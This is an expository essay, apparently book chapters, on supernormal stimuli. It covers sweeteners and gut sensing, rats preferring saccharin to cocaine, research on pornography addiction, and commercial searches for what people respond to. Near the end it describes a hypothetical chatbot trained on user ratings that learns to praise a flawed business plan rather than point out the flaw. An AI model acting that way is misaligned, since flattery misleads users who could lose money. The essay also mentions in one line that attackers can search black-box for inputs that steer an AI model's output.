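The gut sensor also relies on a cue. It detects molecules that fit a transporter, usually glucose. MDG activates this sensor without supplying energy, much as saccharin does on the tongue, and mice learned to prefer it. Fructose, in contrast, supplies energy but isn't detected by the sensor. Tan and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could develop sweeteners that activate both the tongue and gut sensors and so reduce people's drive to consume sugar. Such sweeteners would remove the difference that lets mice learn to tell sugar from sweetener.

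The gut signal doesn't always decide the choice, either. *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* describes food-restricted rats that pressed levers for small drinks and came to prefer saccharin to glucose solutions of 4 to 8 per cent. Tan's team used a glucose solution of nearly 11 per cent and a sweetener solution matched to it in initial appeal. A large enough advantage in taste may therefore outweigh the gut signal, at least when the glucose is dilute.

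Sweetness without nutrition also seems to become less reinforcing with experience. In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, animals preferred and drank more of a sweet liquid for its taste alone, but they did not work harder for it over time, as they did for sugar. After earlier exposure, saccharin triggered much less dopamine release, while sugar's effect did not fade in this way.

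### Saccharin against cocaine

Even so, saccharin can be a powerful reward. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats two levers. One delivered 0.25 mg of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day, the rats sampled each lever twice and then chose between them eight times. They had free access to food and water in their home cages. Overall, 94 per cent of the rats preferred saccharin.

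Lenoir and colleagues tested several simpler explanations:

- **Thirst.** When the alternative was plain water, rats preferred cocaine.
- **Too little cocaine.** Raising the dose to 1.5 mg, half the amount that causes convulsions, did not change the preference.
- **Speed.** Cocaine took about six seconds to act, while saccharin arrived in under two. Delaying saccharin by up to 18 seconds reduced the preference slightly but did not reverse it.
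- **Lack of experience with cocaine.** Eleven rats first had six hours' access a day for about three weeks, during which their intake rose from 7 to 26 mg a day. They also switched to saccharin.

A separate group of ten rats showed the same preference for a 4 per cent sugar solution. Taste probably accounted for most of the appeal, because a rat that took every available drink would have swallowed only about 3 millilitres a day, containing roughly half a kilocalorie.

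Cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum far more than sweet drinks do, yet the rats chose the sweet drink. The size of a dopamine response is therefore a poor guide to what an animal will choose, which also limits what we can infer from the small response to milkshakes in Darcey's brain scans. Lenoir and colleagues consider whether cocaine was less attractive because it also causes stress. Rats new to the drug hesitated before pressing the cocaine lever. Heavy users no longer hesitated significantly, but they still chose saccharin.

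The result may not extend to primates. In one earlier study, monkeys preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sugar pellet, perhaps because a dry pellet is less rewarding than a drink or because monkeys are more susceptible to cocaine.

Lenoir and colleagues speculate that very sweet drinks are supernormal stimuli. They argue that sweet receptors evolved in environments where sugar was scarce, so modern drinks stimulate them abnormally strongly and could override self-control. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it compared intense sweetness with cocaine rather than with the sweetness of natural foods. The 4 per cent sugar solution that rats preferred to cocaine also contained less than half as much sugar as an ordinary cola, so it was not extremely sweet. A preference for saccharin over cocaine doesn't show that saccharin is addictive, or that drinking it harmed the rats.

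### The decoupling hypothesis

If sweeteners harm people, they may do so by weakening the body's learned response to sweetness. The psychologists Susan Swithers and Terry Davidson proposed that sweetness helps control appetite because it predicts energy. Someone who often tastes sweetness without getting energy would learn that it doesn't reliably predict energy. Sweetness would then do less to prepare the body for food, and the person might overeat even when the food contained sugar.

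One proposed mechanism is an early release of insulin, which begins when a person senses food, before sugar reaches the blood. Kowalczyk and Tworowska (2026), in *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, point out that this response varies a lot between people and that its importance is unclear.

The mouse experiments suggest a limit to the hypothesis. Tan's mice learned which bottle contained sugar even though the sweetness of the other went unrewarded. People who can tell a diet cola from a sugary one might also learn a separate expectation for each. Decoupling should do the most damage when sugary and diet products are hard to tell apart, or when the same food contains both sugar and sweetener.

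A 2020 study by Dalenberg and colleagues is often cited in support of decoupling. Over two weeks, 45 healthy adults each had seven drinks containing sucralose, ordinary sugar, or sucralose with maltodextrin, a carbohydrate that tastes much less sweet than sugar. Insulin sensitivity fell and the brain's response to sweet taste changed in people who had sucralose with maltodextrin, but not in those who had sucralose alone. Chen and colleagues report in their review that sucralose reduced insulin sensitivity, but they don't mention that this happened only when it was combined with a carbohydrate.

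The simplest version of the hypothesis does not easily explain this pattern, because the sweet drink with almost no energy was the harmless one. Decoupling could still explain the result if the harm comes from a mismatch between the amounts of sweetness and energy, but the sucralose-only drink should have caused that mismatch too.

Other researchers have disputed Dalenberg and colleagues' choice of comparison drinks and whether the sweetener itself caused the effect. The combined drink differed from the sucralose drink in its carbohydrate, and from the sugar drink in both its sweetener and its type of carbohydrate, so neither comparison isolates the effect of sucralose. Dalenberg and colleagues also added a group that had the carbohydrate without sucralose and found no effect, which suggests that the combination mattered rather than the carbohydrate alone. Chen and colleagues describe a study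 in which 17 healthy adults took 136 mg of sucralose a day for two weeks without a significant effect on glucose metabolism. That dose was more than four times the average daily dose in Dalenberg's study for a person weighing 70 kg, but a study this small could have missed a modest effect.

### Appetite after a sweetened drink

The decoupling hypothesis also predicts that regular users of sweeteners will be hungrier or eat more. In an older experiment, Rogers and colleagues found that hunger fell after a drink containing aspartame, then rose within an hour above its level after water. This seemed to support the hypothesis, but people did not eat more afterwards, and most later studies found that drinks containing sweeteners affect hunger much as water does.

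In *Acute and Prolonged Effects of Sweeteners and Sweetness Enhancers on Postprandial Appetite*, Andersen, Kjølbæk and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in appetite over several months. Their participants came from SWEET, a year-long European trial in which people with overweight or obesity lost weight and then followed a healthy diet with or without sweeteners. The researchers tested appetite at the start, after two months of weight loss, and after four months on the assigned diet. On each test day, participants ate a standard breakfast and two hours later had either water or a drink as sweet as one containing 50 grams of sugar. They then ate as much pizza as they wanted.

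At every measurement after the drink, the sweetener group's desire for something sweet was about 19 to 28 points lower than the water group's on a 100-point scale. The two groups ate similar amounts of pizza. Four months of eating sweeteners did not detectably change either result, although the decoupling hypothesis predicts worse appetite control.

This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because only 26 people took part and 16 completed the last test day. Andersen and colleagues estimate that some measures would have needed up to 108 people per group. The drink also may not have caused all of the reduced desire for sweet food, because the sweetener group already wanted sweet food less just before drinking it, after adjustment for how much people liked the taste of the breakfast. Pizza is savoury, so the meal didn't test whether people would have eaten fewer sweets.

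Larger trials have had similar results. Andersen and colleagues cite the Sweet Tooth trial, in which 180 healthy volunteers ate diets with high, medium or low amounts of sweet-tasting food for six months. Their liking for sweetness did not change. In another six-month trial, people given sweetened drinks reduced the energy they got from sugars and desserts more than people given water did.

Children might be more vulnerable, since they are still learning what to eat. Kowalczyk and Tworowska consider an 18-month Dutch trial called DRINK the strongest long-term evidence about children's appetite. In one part of the trial, 203 children aged 7 to 11 were assigned a daily drink containing either sugar or sweeteners, and 146 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in how full they felt after the drink. The children liked and wanted the sugary drink slightly more. Their gut may have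 detected the sugar, but a small difference in taste could also explain the result. Kowalczyk and Tworowska found too little evidence to say whether consuming sweeteners for years changes how much sweetness children prefer.

### The WHO guideline and the trials

In 2023 the World Health Organization recommended against using non-sugar sweeteners to control weight or reduce the risk of chronic disease. The recommendation is conditional because the evidence has limits, and it is separate from the safety assessments that set acceptable daily intakes. In 2020 an expert panel had concluded that sweeteners do not impair blood glucose control and are useful for reducing sugar intake. According to Andersen and colleagues, the WHO seems to have given more weight to observational studies, and the panel more to randomised trials.

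Observational studies have linked sweeteners to weight gain, heart disease and cancer. One French study of more than 100,000 people found a higher cardiovascular risk among those who consumed more sweeteners. But people often switch to diet drinks because they are gaining weight or have been told to cut down on sugar, so these links may reflect reverse causation, in which an outcome, or an early stage of it, leads to the supposed cause.

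An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are on course to gain 5 kg and the other 800 to gain 1 kg. Half of the first group choose diet drinks, compared with a tenth of the second, and the drinks have no effect on weight. The diet drinkers gain 3.2 kg on average and everyone else gains 1.5 kg. Even if the drinks prevented 1 kg of weight gain, the people who chose them would still gain 0.7 kg more than the rest. Assigning the drinks at random would remove this bias, because both groups would contain about the same share of people on course to gain 5 kg.

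Randomised trials disagree with each other less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Let *S* be the energy in the drink that a sweetened one replaces, and *c* the fraction of that energy people make up by eating more. The energy saved is then

*S* × (1 − *c*).

If a diet drink replaces a 140 kcal cola and people make up 40 per cent of the difference, they save 84 kcal. If it replaces water, it removes no calories, so any effect on energy intake must come from the sweetener itself. Kowalczyk and Tworowska report that trials replacing sugar with sweeteners generally find lower energy intake or less weight gain. Trials comparing sweeteners with water find similar short-term energy intake, but longer-term results are less consistent.

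The saving also depends on people giving up sugar. In a study of 450 Chilean three-year-olds, 76 per cent consumed at least one sweetener, but those who consumed more did not eat less sugar overall. Tan and colleagues think sweeteners have done little to reduce sugar consumption because they don't activate the gut pathway. People may also add diet products to what they already eat.

Calorie-free sweeteners therefore seem to help modestly when they replace sugar and to do little when they replace water. The trials are too short to rule out diseases that take decades to develop, and the observational studies that last long enough can't easily separate the effects of sweeteners from the reasons people choose them.

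## Pornography and the dispute over addiction

A diet drink provides sweetness without the energy that sweetness used to indicate. Pornography similarly provides sexual stimulation without a partner, and so without any chance of conception. People often run together three claims about it:

- Pornography sets off evolved sexual responses when no partner is present.
- Pornography is a supernormal stimulus.
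- Pornography is addictive.

Hardly anyone disputes that pornography triggers evolved responses. Gola, Wordecha and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Sexual Stimuli—Cue or Reward?*, review evidence that people enjoy sexual images that match their preferences, and that activity in the ventral striatum rises with their enjoyment. In one task, participants had to press the correct button within a second to win money or see an erotic picture. They responded about as quickly for the pictures as for the money.

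A picture of an ordinary naked person may be arousing without any exaggeration, much as a wooden egg of normal size may get a gull to sit. Even a supernormal stimulus wouldn't have to be addictive, because addiction involves losing control over a behaviour, not just responding strongly.

### Which cue is exaggerated

In *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction*, Love, Laier and colleagues (2015) suggest that some internet activities are supernormal because they can deliver "unending stimulation". *Is Internet Pornography Causing Sexual Dysfunctions?* makes a more detailed argument, citing evidence that video is more arousing than other pornography or fantasy, that new sexual images are more arousing than familiar ones, and that people respond more to material they choose themselves than to material someone else chose.

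None of these comparisons includes a real partner. Ross-Smith's chicks pecked a red rod more than a flat card head, but this didn't show that they would prefer the rod to a living gull. Video might likewise be more arousing than a photograph because it is a closer copy of real sex. That would make the photograph a weak stimulus, but it wouldn't show that the video is supernormal.

The performers' bodies are the most obvious candidate for an exaggerated cue. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* calls pornography supernormal because its sexual stimuli tend to be superior to what a person is likely to experience in real life. But Sculley and Watkins (2022), in *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0*, cite a finding that men who use pornography are particularly drawn to amateur material. Amateur performers may still be better looking than average, but this preference fits poorly with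 the idea that unusual bodies are the main attraction.

The number of apparent partners is a better candidate. Someone who opens a new video every five minutes sees at least twelve new people in an hour, perhaps as many as there are adults of the opposite sex in a small foraging band. No ancestral environment supplied new, apparently willing partners at that rate.

### New partners and new images

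In many species, a male that has lost interest in one female becomes aroused again when a new one appears. Biologists call this the Coolidge effect. It could be adaptive for males that can father young with several females. Suppose each mating has an independent 50 per cent chance of causing a pregnancy. A second mating with the same female adds 25 percentage points to her chance of pregnancy, while a first mating with another female adds 50 to hers.

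People show something similar with films. *Novelty, conditioning and attentional bias to sexual rewards* (Banca, Morris and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which healthy men found an explicit film less and less arousing as they watched it repeatedly. A new film restored their arousal to its earlier level.

Banca and colleagues then tested whether novelty matters more to men with compulsive sexual behaviour. They showed 22 such men and 40 other men pictures of undressed women, dressed women and furniture. The men later chose repeatedly between a familiar picture and a new one of the same kind, with a chance of winning £1 each time. Both pictures were equally likely to win, so a consistent choice reflected a preference. When the pictures were sexual, the compulsive group preferred the new one more strongly than the other men did. But the test used only one new picture of each kind,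 which appeared in 20 trials, so it can't have stayed new for long.

In a popular 2012 talk, Gary Wilson claimed that pornography's constant novelty could also damage men's relationships with real women. Sculley and Watkins tested a small part of this claim. They asked 123 heterosexual men to rate the faces and bodies of five women from 1 to 7. The men then watched a one-minute slideshow of pornographic actresses, who were clothed, nude or having intercourse. Afterwards they rated the same five women and five new ones.

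Sculley and Watkins predicted that the sexual slideshows would make the familiar women less attractive than before, but they found no such effect. They did find that the slideshows made a difference when they compared the familiar women with new ones.

| Slideshow | Familiar women | New women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed | 4.17 | 3.88 | 0.29 |
| Intercourse | 4.04 | 3.91 | 0.13 |
| Nude | 4.00 | 3.94 | 0.06 |

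The men's preference for familiar women was smaller after the sexual slideshows, but it never became a preference for new ones. In a second experiment, 82 homosexual men saw the clothed or the nude slideshow, and how they judged familiar women relative to new ones did not depend on which they saw. This fits the idea that arousal caused the change in heterosexual men. But the "familiar" women were strangers whom the men had seen once before, so the result is weak evidence of how they would see a partner.

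These experiments suggest that novelty contributes to sexual arousal. They don't show that pornography is more arousing than real sex, because a new partner is novel too. A fair test would compare a new video with a new partner, or a familiar video with a familiar partner.

### Pornography or a partner

The jewel beetles that tried to mate with beer bottles ignored fertile females nearby, but none of these experiments gave people a comparable choice between pornography and an available partner. Such a test would raise ethical and practical problems. Researchers could instead ask couples to keep a nightly diary of whether both partners wanted sex and whether either chose pornography over it. A person might choose pornography because it takes less effort or because the couple had just argued, so couples would also have to record why.

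The closest evidence comes from people who already have problems. Voon, Mole and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Correlates of Sexual Cue Reactivity*, studied 19 men with compulsive sexual behaviour. Eleven said that excessive use of explicit material had reduced their libido or erections with women, though not with the material itself. Pornography may have caused these difficulties, but men who find sex with a partner difficult may also turn to pornography. Sculley and Watkins reviewed other research and report little consistent evidence that pornography harms heterosexual men's sexual functioning.

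Some people say they prefer imaginary partners. Karhulahti and Välisalo (2021), in *Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia*, analysed 71 online discussions about love or desire for fictional characters. Admirers saw some characters as more competent than real people, or better in other ways, which the researchers compare to a supernormal stimulus. But these people had joined the discussions because of such feelings, and many were distressed that the character could not love them back. Their posts suggest that a fictional character can be strongly attractive, but don't show how common this is or what these people would choose if a suitable partner were available.

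Evidence of harm is mixed. Sculley and Watkins cite a study that followed a representative sample of American couples and found that pornography use predicted lower marital quality for men and higher marital quality for women. Following couples over time helps establish which came first, but the result for men could still reflect marriages that were already deteriorating, since unhappy marriages are also associated with pornography use. Sculley and Watkins also cite survey data in which the general decline in sexual activity was greater among people who abstained from pornography. That is hard to reconcile with pornography replacing partnered sex across the population, though it could still do so in some couples.

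*Pornography Use Could Lead to Addiction* reports associations between pornography use, sex hormones and semen measures in Chinese students, which suggest a possible biological harm. Pornography use was also associated with masturbation, and recent ejaculation can itself change a semen sample. The study was exploratory and can't show that pornography reduced anyone's fertility.

Judged by the four questions, pornography uses sexual cues and plausibly exaggerates the supply of new partners. None of these studies tested the preference directly, and any harm probably varies widely between people. *The impact of internet pornography addiction on brain function* still calls pornography a supernormal stimulus in its introduction, as if this were already established.

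### The case for addiction

People who think pornography can be addictive argue mainly that some users show the same changes in motivation as people addicted to drugs. This argument doesn't depend on pornography being a supernormal stimulus.

Love and colleagues describe addiction as a cycle that begins when a drug causes a surge of dopamine and the person learns to repeat whatever produced it. With heavy use, the reward system becomes less sensitive, so the person needs more for the same effect and feels anxious, low or irritable without it. Finally, reminders of the drug trigger craving, while the brain's ability to restrain the behaviour weakens. In this model, withdrawal means the bad mood, so a behaviour could cause it without putting any chemical into the body. Love and colleagues argue that pornography can cause the same cycle, and point out that American psychiatrists already classify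 gambling disorder with drug addictions.

One influential theory of addiction predicts that wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines. Voon and colleagues looked for this pattern by showing nine-second video clips to their 19 compulsive men and 19 other men. The compulsive men averaged about 13 hours a week watching explicit material, and the others less than two. The compulsive men reported more sexual desire than the others after the explicit clips, but did not like the clips significantly more.

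The separation between wanting and liking was not very clear. The compulsive group liked the explicit clips more than the other men did, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and liked the milder erotic clips significantly more. With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two groups liked the explicit clips equally.

In brain scans, the compulsive group responded more strongly to explicit clips, relative to exciting sports clips, in the ventral striatum, the amygdala and the dorsal anterior cingulate. Drug cues activate the same three regions in people with addictions. The researchers had chosen these regions in advance, a legitimate way to reduce the risk of a chance result. They found no significant difference between the groups when they compared activity across the whole brain and all the clips. Food, money and erotic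 images also activate the ventral striatum and amygdala in healthy people, so activity there alone doesn't identify addiction.

Attention provides another parallel. In a dot-probe task, two pictures appear briefly, a dot replaces one of them, and the participant responds to the dot. People who respond faster when the dot replaces a sexual picture were probably already looking at it. *Cognitive processes related to problematic pornography use (PPU)* reviews an experiment in which 22 patients showed more of this bias than 44 other people, but only for explicit pictures. In another experiment, regular users responded faster than light users whether the dot replaced a sexual picture or a neutral one, so their faster responses did not show a bias towards sexual pictures.

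Love and colleagues also cite a study of 64 healthy men in which those who watched more pornography had less grey matter in part of the striatum and a weaker response to sexual photographs. The study examined the men only once, so it can't show whether heavy use caused these differences or whether men with such brains are more inclined to watch pornography.

### A weaker response to sexual pictures

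Some of the evidence against the addiction model comes from electrical activity recorded at the scalp. About a third of a second after someone sees an emotionally important picture, their brain produces a signal called the late positive potential. Cocaine users produce a larger signal when they see pictures of cocaine, as do problem gamblers when they see pictures of gambling. If pornography is addictive, problem users should produce a larger signal than other people when they see sexual pictures.

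In *Modulation of late positive potentials by sexual images in problem users*, Prause, Steele and colleagues (2015) compared 55 people who had trouble controlling their pornography viewing with 67 who did not. Each participant saw 225 photographs, 38 of them sexual, for one second each. Problem users with a strong desire for sex with a partner had a weaker response to the sexual pictures, the opposite of what the addiction model seemed to predict.

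An earlier study by the same group, *Sexual desire, not hypersexuality, is related to neurophysiological responses* (Steele, Staley and colleagues, 2013), had also failed to support the model. Participants' brain responses to sexual pictures were unrelated to their scores on questionnaires about excessive sexual behaviour. The researchers thought the responses might instead reflect high sexual desire. Love and colleagues object that the study had no control group and that people with more desire for a partner had smaller responses, which fits that interpretation badly.

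They also criticise Prause's experiment for testing men and women together, using questionnaires not validated for pornography addiction, and failing to screen participants for other disorders. They argue, too, that the weaker response could itself be a sign of addiction. Frequent viewers of explicit videos may have become so used to them that a still photograph has little effect, much as one beer has little effect on a heavy drinker.

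This may be true, but it makes the addiction model difficult to test. Love and colleagues count both the stronger response in Voon's experiment and the weaker one in Prause's as support for it. They could defend this by showing that the same people respond strongly to videos and weakly to photographs, but neither experiment showed participants both.

The participants were also very different. Prause's problem users watched pornography for 3.8 hours a week, less than a third as much as Voon's. Voon's team used psychiatric interviews to confirm that the men met proposed criteria for compulsive sexual behaviour. Prause's team was not allowed to recruit patients and relied on questionnaires and the experimenter's judgement. Prause's results may therefore apply to people who worry about fairly moderate use, and Voon's to a smaller group with more severe problems.

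### Cues and rewards in the laboratory

Gola and colleagues explain that the same brain response to a sexual picture can count for or against addiction, depending on whether the picture is a cue or a reward. A cue predicts a reward, as the sight of a bottle predicts a drink. Addiction typically strengthens the brain's response to cues, while the response to the reward itself stays the same or weakens. Researchers therefore have to decide which of the two a picture is before they can interpret their results.

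| A sexual picture acts as | Response in problem users that would support addiction |
|---|---|
| a cue | stronger than in other people |
| a reward | weaker than in other people |

Gola and colleagues reviewed 40 brain studies published between 2013 and 2016 and found that 16 treated sexual images as rewards, nine as cues, one as both and the rest as neither. They argue that pornography usually acts as a cue at home, because it leads to masturbation and orgasm. In a laboratory, the picture is the reward, because the participant can expect nothing beyond it.

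On this view, addiction should produce the weaker response that Prause found. But the stronger response to explicit clips that Voon found, one of the main findings in favour of the addiction model, becomes evidence against it. Supporters can't use the cue interpretation for one experiment and the reward interpretation for the other without showing why the situations differed.

The distinction between home and laboratory may not be so sharp, either. In an old experiment that Gola and colleagues cite, 24.5 per cent of men masturbated on the day they had watched sexual images in a laboratory, compared with 12.5 per cent on other days. For some participants, the images may have been cues for masturbation that they planned for later.

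Another experiment by Gola's team avoids much of this ambiguity. Men first saw a symbol showing whether they could win an erotic picture or money, and later saw the picture or the money. *Ventral Striatal Reactivity in Compulsive Sexual Behaviors* reports that symbols predicting erotic pictures evoked a stronger response in the ventral striatum in 28 men with compulsive sexual behaviour than in 24 other men. The groups did not differ in their responses to the pictures themselves, to money or to symbols predicting money.

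This is the best imaging evidence described here for the addiction model, because it separates wanting from receiving. If the men just enjoyed sexual pictures more, one might expect a stronger response to the pictures too. However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. With groups of that size, a difference must be at least about 0.8 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and with Voon's two groups of 19, it must be about 0.9. *Sex differences in compulsive sexual behavior disorder* notes that there are few imaging studies of the condition, and those by Voon and Gola included only heterosexual men.

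### The World Health Organization's diagnosis

The eleventh edition of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) includes compulsive sexual behaviour disorder. Awan, Aamir and colleagues (2021), in *Internet and Pornography Use During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, quote the ICD-11's description of the disorder as a persistent failure to control intense, repetitive sexual impulses or urges. The behaviour may become the centre of someone's life and continue despite broken relationships, trouble at work or damage to health. It can involve pornography or other sexual behaviour, so the diagnosis is not equivalent to pornography addiction.

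The ICD-11 classes the condition as an impulse-control disorder, not an addiction. This is cautious, because clinicians can recognise and treat a loss of control without agreeing on its cause. The classification doesn't rule out mechanisms shared with addiction. According to Awan and colleagues, the behaviour may begin because it is pleasurable and continue because it relieves bad feelings. Love and colleagues describe drug addiction as progressing in the same way.

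The American manual, the DSM-5, omits the diagnosis. Its 2013 edition listed internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study but stated that excessive viewing of online pornography was not comparable. Love and colleagues consider this inconsistent because both behaviours activate much of the same reward system and can have similar psychological and social consequences. But chess and music also activate the reward system, so the argument depends on evidence that each behaviour leads to harm and loss of control.

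Voon and colleagues report that compulsive sexual behaviour affects about 2 to 4 per cent of young adults in community and college samples, though estimates vary with the definition. Sculley and Watkins cite a survey in which 46 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women reported using pornography in a given week. Even if 4 per cent of men had the condition and all of them used pornography every week, they would make up fewer than one in ten of the men who use it in a given week. A stimulus can be addictive for a minority, as alcohol is, but any explanation also has to account for the large majority of users who keep control.

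### Moral disapproval

Some people believe they are addicted to pornography because they think any use of it is wrong. The ICD-11 therefore excludes distress that comes entirely from moral judgement or disapproval of one's own sexual behaviour. Someone who watches for ten minutes a month doesn't meet the criteria just by feeling terrible about it.

Moral incongruence is researchers' term for a conflict between people's behaviour and their moral beliefs. The psychologist Joshua Grubbs and his colleagues did much of the research on it. Prause and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Grubbs's team as evidence that religiosity inflates people's perception of having a problem. Awan and colleagues report that even a normal amount of viewing can cause distress and preoccupation in people who disapprove of pornography.

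Suppose a study recruits 100 people who say they are addicted to pornography, of whom 50 have lost control of their use and 50 are light users who disapprove of it. If loss of control raises a brain response by 0.8 standard deviations and disapproval has no effect, the group's average rises by only 0.4. A small study would probably miss this difference, even though the effect is real in half of its participants.

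Prause's experiment may have had this problem. To join the control group, people who used pornography had to say they were fine with their use, so the two groups differed in how they felt about pornography as well as in how well they controlled their use. Prause and colleagues tried to limit the influence of religiosity by choosing a questionnaire that asked about actual consequences as well as worries, but the experiment included no group who disapproved of pornography and had no difficulty controlling their use.

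Moral incongruence can't explain everything, though. Two of Voon's 19 participants had lost jobs for using explicit material at work, and three had spent between £7,000 and £15,000. A person can also disapprove of pornography and be unable to stop watching it. The disapproval may then add to the distress without having caused the loss of control.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would compare four groups: people who can't control their heavy pornography use, people who use just as much without problems, light users distressed by moral disapproval, and light users comfortable with their use. Researchers would measure everyone's sexual desire. They would also record brain activity, effort and enjoyment separately while each participant saw symbols that predict sexual pictures or money, followed by the pictures or money.

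If addiction is the right model, people who have lost control should respond more to the symbols than equally heavy users who have not, and work harder for the pictures without enjoying them more. If they merely have high sexual desire, they should both want and enjoy the pictures more, and adjusting for desire should remove the difference between them and other heavy users. If moral disapproval is the main cause of their distress, they should resemble the distressed light users and show no unusual response to the symbols.

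The experiment should also include the comparison that Gola and colleagues propose, between sessions in which participants can reach orgasm during or soon after the study and sessions in which they can't. A sexual picture should act more like a cue in the first kind of session. The researchers would have to state in advance which response they expect in each kind, so that they couldn't count both a stronger and a weaker response as support for the same theory.

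## Commercial product design as a search for what people respond to

A pornography site can find out what keeps people watching even if it has no theory of addiction. It can show visitors different preview pictures, record which ones they click, and use more pictures like those. A firm that sells snacks or runs a social media app can do the same by varying the product, measuring how people respond and keeping whatever sells.

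On one view, such a firm is searching from outside for what triggers people's evolved rewards. Carlos Ponce's team searched in a similar way for the pictures that made single neurons in monkeys fire most. An attacker can also search for inputs that make an AI model produce a desired output, by making small changes to an input and keeping those that push the output toward the one they want. None of these searches requires knowing how the target works inside.

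### What the search needs

The search works best when what people respond to is stable, because last year's results are still useful. A liking for sweetness changes much less than a taste in hairstyles. Trials also have to be cheap, since many variations will make the product worse or have no effect.

The search for what people respond to needs quick feedback. People can rate a drink's taste in seconds, but a firm might wait decades to learn how the drink affects their hearts. Even a firm that cared equally about taste and health would therefore improve the taste much faster.

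Stable targets, cheap trials and quick feedback would also help a firm design a more comfortable wheelchair. The search becomes adversarial only when the seller's aim differs from the buyer's. How much they differ depends partly on how the firm earns money. An app that sells advertising gains from every extra hour of use, while one that charges a fixed monthly fee gains only if people renew.

John and colleagues give social media and markets as examples of proxy failure. A social media company selects videos by clicks or viewing time, as a proxy for something like entertainment. The market in turn selects companies by profit, as a proxy for prosperity and wellbeing. The company is therefore the regulator of its videos and an agent in the market, and neither form of selection directly measures whether users are better off.

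### Finding the bliss point

The bliss point is the amount of an ingredient, such as sugar, at which people like a food most. The American market researcher Howard Moskowitz pioneered methods for finding it.

Suppose that a firm makes three versions of a soft drink, with 6, 10 and 14 per cent sugar. Tasters rate them on a nine-point scale, and the averages are 5, 7 and 6. The firm then fits a curve through these points. If *s* is the percentage of sugar, the predicted liking is

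*L(s)* = 7 + 0.125(*s* − 10) − 0.094(*s* − 10)².

The curve peaks at about 10.7 per cent, so the firm chooses that amount, although nobody has tasted it. The firm would normally test the new version before selling it.

Real products vary in several ways at once. A developer quoted in the trade magazine Prepared Foods describes making 10 to 15 formulas with different key attributes and analysing how consumers respond to them. According to a textbook chapter from NZIFST, New Zealand's institute of food science and technology, developers look for the best combination of attributes as well as the best level of each.

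An average can also hide differences between people. Suppose that half the tasters like 7 per cent sugar best and the other half 13 per cent. Each rates their favourite version 8, and their rating falls by 0.1 times the square of the distance from it in percentage points. The average rating peaks at 10 per cent, where everyone gives the drink 7.1. A firm that learned about this split could sell both a 7 and a 13 per cent version, giving everyone a drink they rate at 8.

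These tasters reject a drink that is too sweet, whereas the hypothetical gull A always prefers the larger egg. The bliss point may still be far sweeter than most foods our ancestors ate. But the food people like most isn't necessarily the one they eat most of. People in Forde's trial ate more when the food was quick to eat, although they didn't like it any better. A firm that measured only liking would have no reason to choose the texture that is quicker to eat, but one that measured repeat sales might choose it without knowing why it sold.

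The best recipe also depends on what the firm asks tasters. On a "just-about-right" scale, they judge whether a drink is too sweet, not sweet enough or about right. The market research magazine Quirk's describes a study of a fruit drink in which the optimal level of aspartame was 20 per cent lower on this scale than when measured by overall liking. A firm that used liking would therefore have made a sweeter drink than the one its tasters judged about right.

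### Tobacco companies and food

Tobacco companies already knew how to sell an addictive product when they moved into food. *Binge Eating Disorder Is a Social Justice Issue* reports that R J Reynolds owned Hawaiian Punch, while Philip Morris owned Kool-Aid, Capri Sun, Tang, General Foods and Kraft.

*The battle over “food addiction”* describes psychologist Tera Fazzino's analysis of food companies that tobacco companies bought between 1965 and 2002. According to this account, the new owners added sugar to specific products to make them hyper-palatable and increase sales. To show that ownership caused the change, researchers would need to compare recipes before and after each purchase with those of similar foods from other companies. Without that comparison, they couldn't rule out that the tobacco companies bought brands that were already sweet or followed an industry-wide trend.

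Hyper-palatable food is more common in some countries than in others. *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data* covers 17 countries and reports that American foods were more likely to be hyper-palatable than foods from most of the other countries, while Italian and German foods were much less likely to be hyper-palatable. Fazzino, Summo and Pasqualone (2024), in *The Italian food environment may confer protection from hyper-palatable foods*, suggest that Italy may benefit from having kept much of its food production local.

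Small local producers probably can't afford as many trials as a multinational can, so the search account could explain why foods aren't more similar everywhere, even if all firms are trying to appeal to the same human nature. But the comparison can't separate the effect of fewer trials from the effects of tradition, price and local taste.

### Testing an app

Online services can run much larger experiments than a tasting panel. In an A/B test, a service randomly gives some users a new version of a feature and others the existing version, then compares what they do.

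Suppose a video app tests autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. It gives autoplay to 200,000 users and leaves another 200,000 with the old version. Users with the old version watch for an average of 30 minutes a day and those with autoplay for 30.3, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes in each group. The standard error of the difference is about 0.13 minutes, so a gain of 0.3 minutes is unlikely to be due to chance. The firm keeps autoplay and tests another change.

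If average viewing is 30 minutes a day, a 1 per cent increase adds 18 seconds, which no user would notice. But if the firm found 50 such improvements, each adding 1 per cent to the previous total, average viewing would rise to 49 minutes. Unlike a tasting panel, which relies on what people say they think, an A/B test records what they do, so it can also pick up responses that they would rather not have.

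Autoplay and infinite scroll remove a point at which people might stop, but they don't clearly exaggerate any natural cue. They are therefore more like soft food that weakens satiation than like a giant egg.

Choosing what to show each person is a second search. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and staying on it for at least two minutes. Platforms also use A/B tests to find the ranking algorithm that brings the most people back.

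A developer could search in much the same way for chatbot answers that please people, by training the chatbot on users' ratings. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan, and 80 per cent of users approve of an answer that praises the plan, while only 50 per cent approve of one that identifies the flaw. Training on those ratings would favour praise, even if most users would rather learn of the flaw before losing their savings. Ratings collected a year later might favour the honest answer, but they would arrive too late to guide most of the training.

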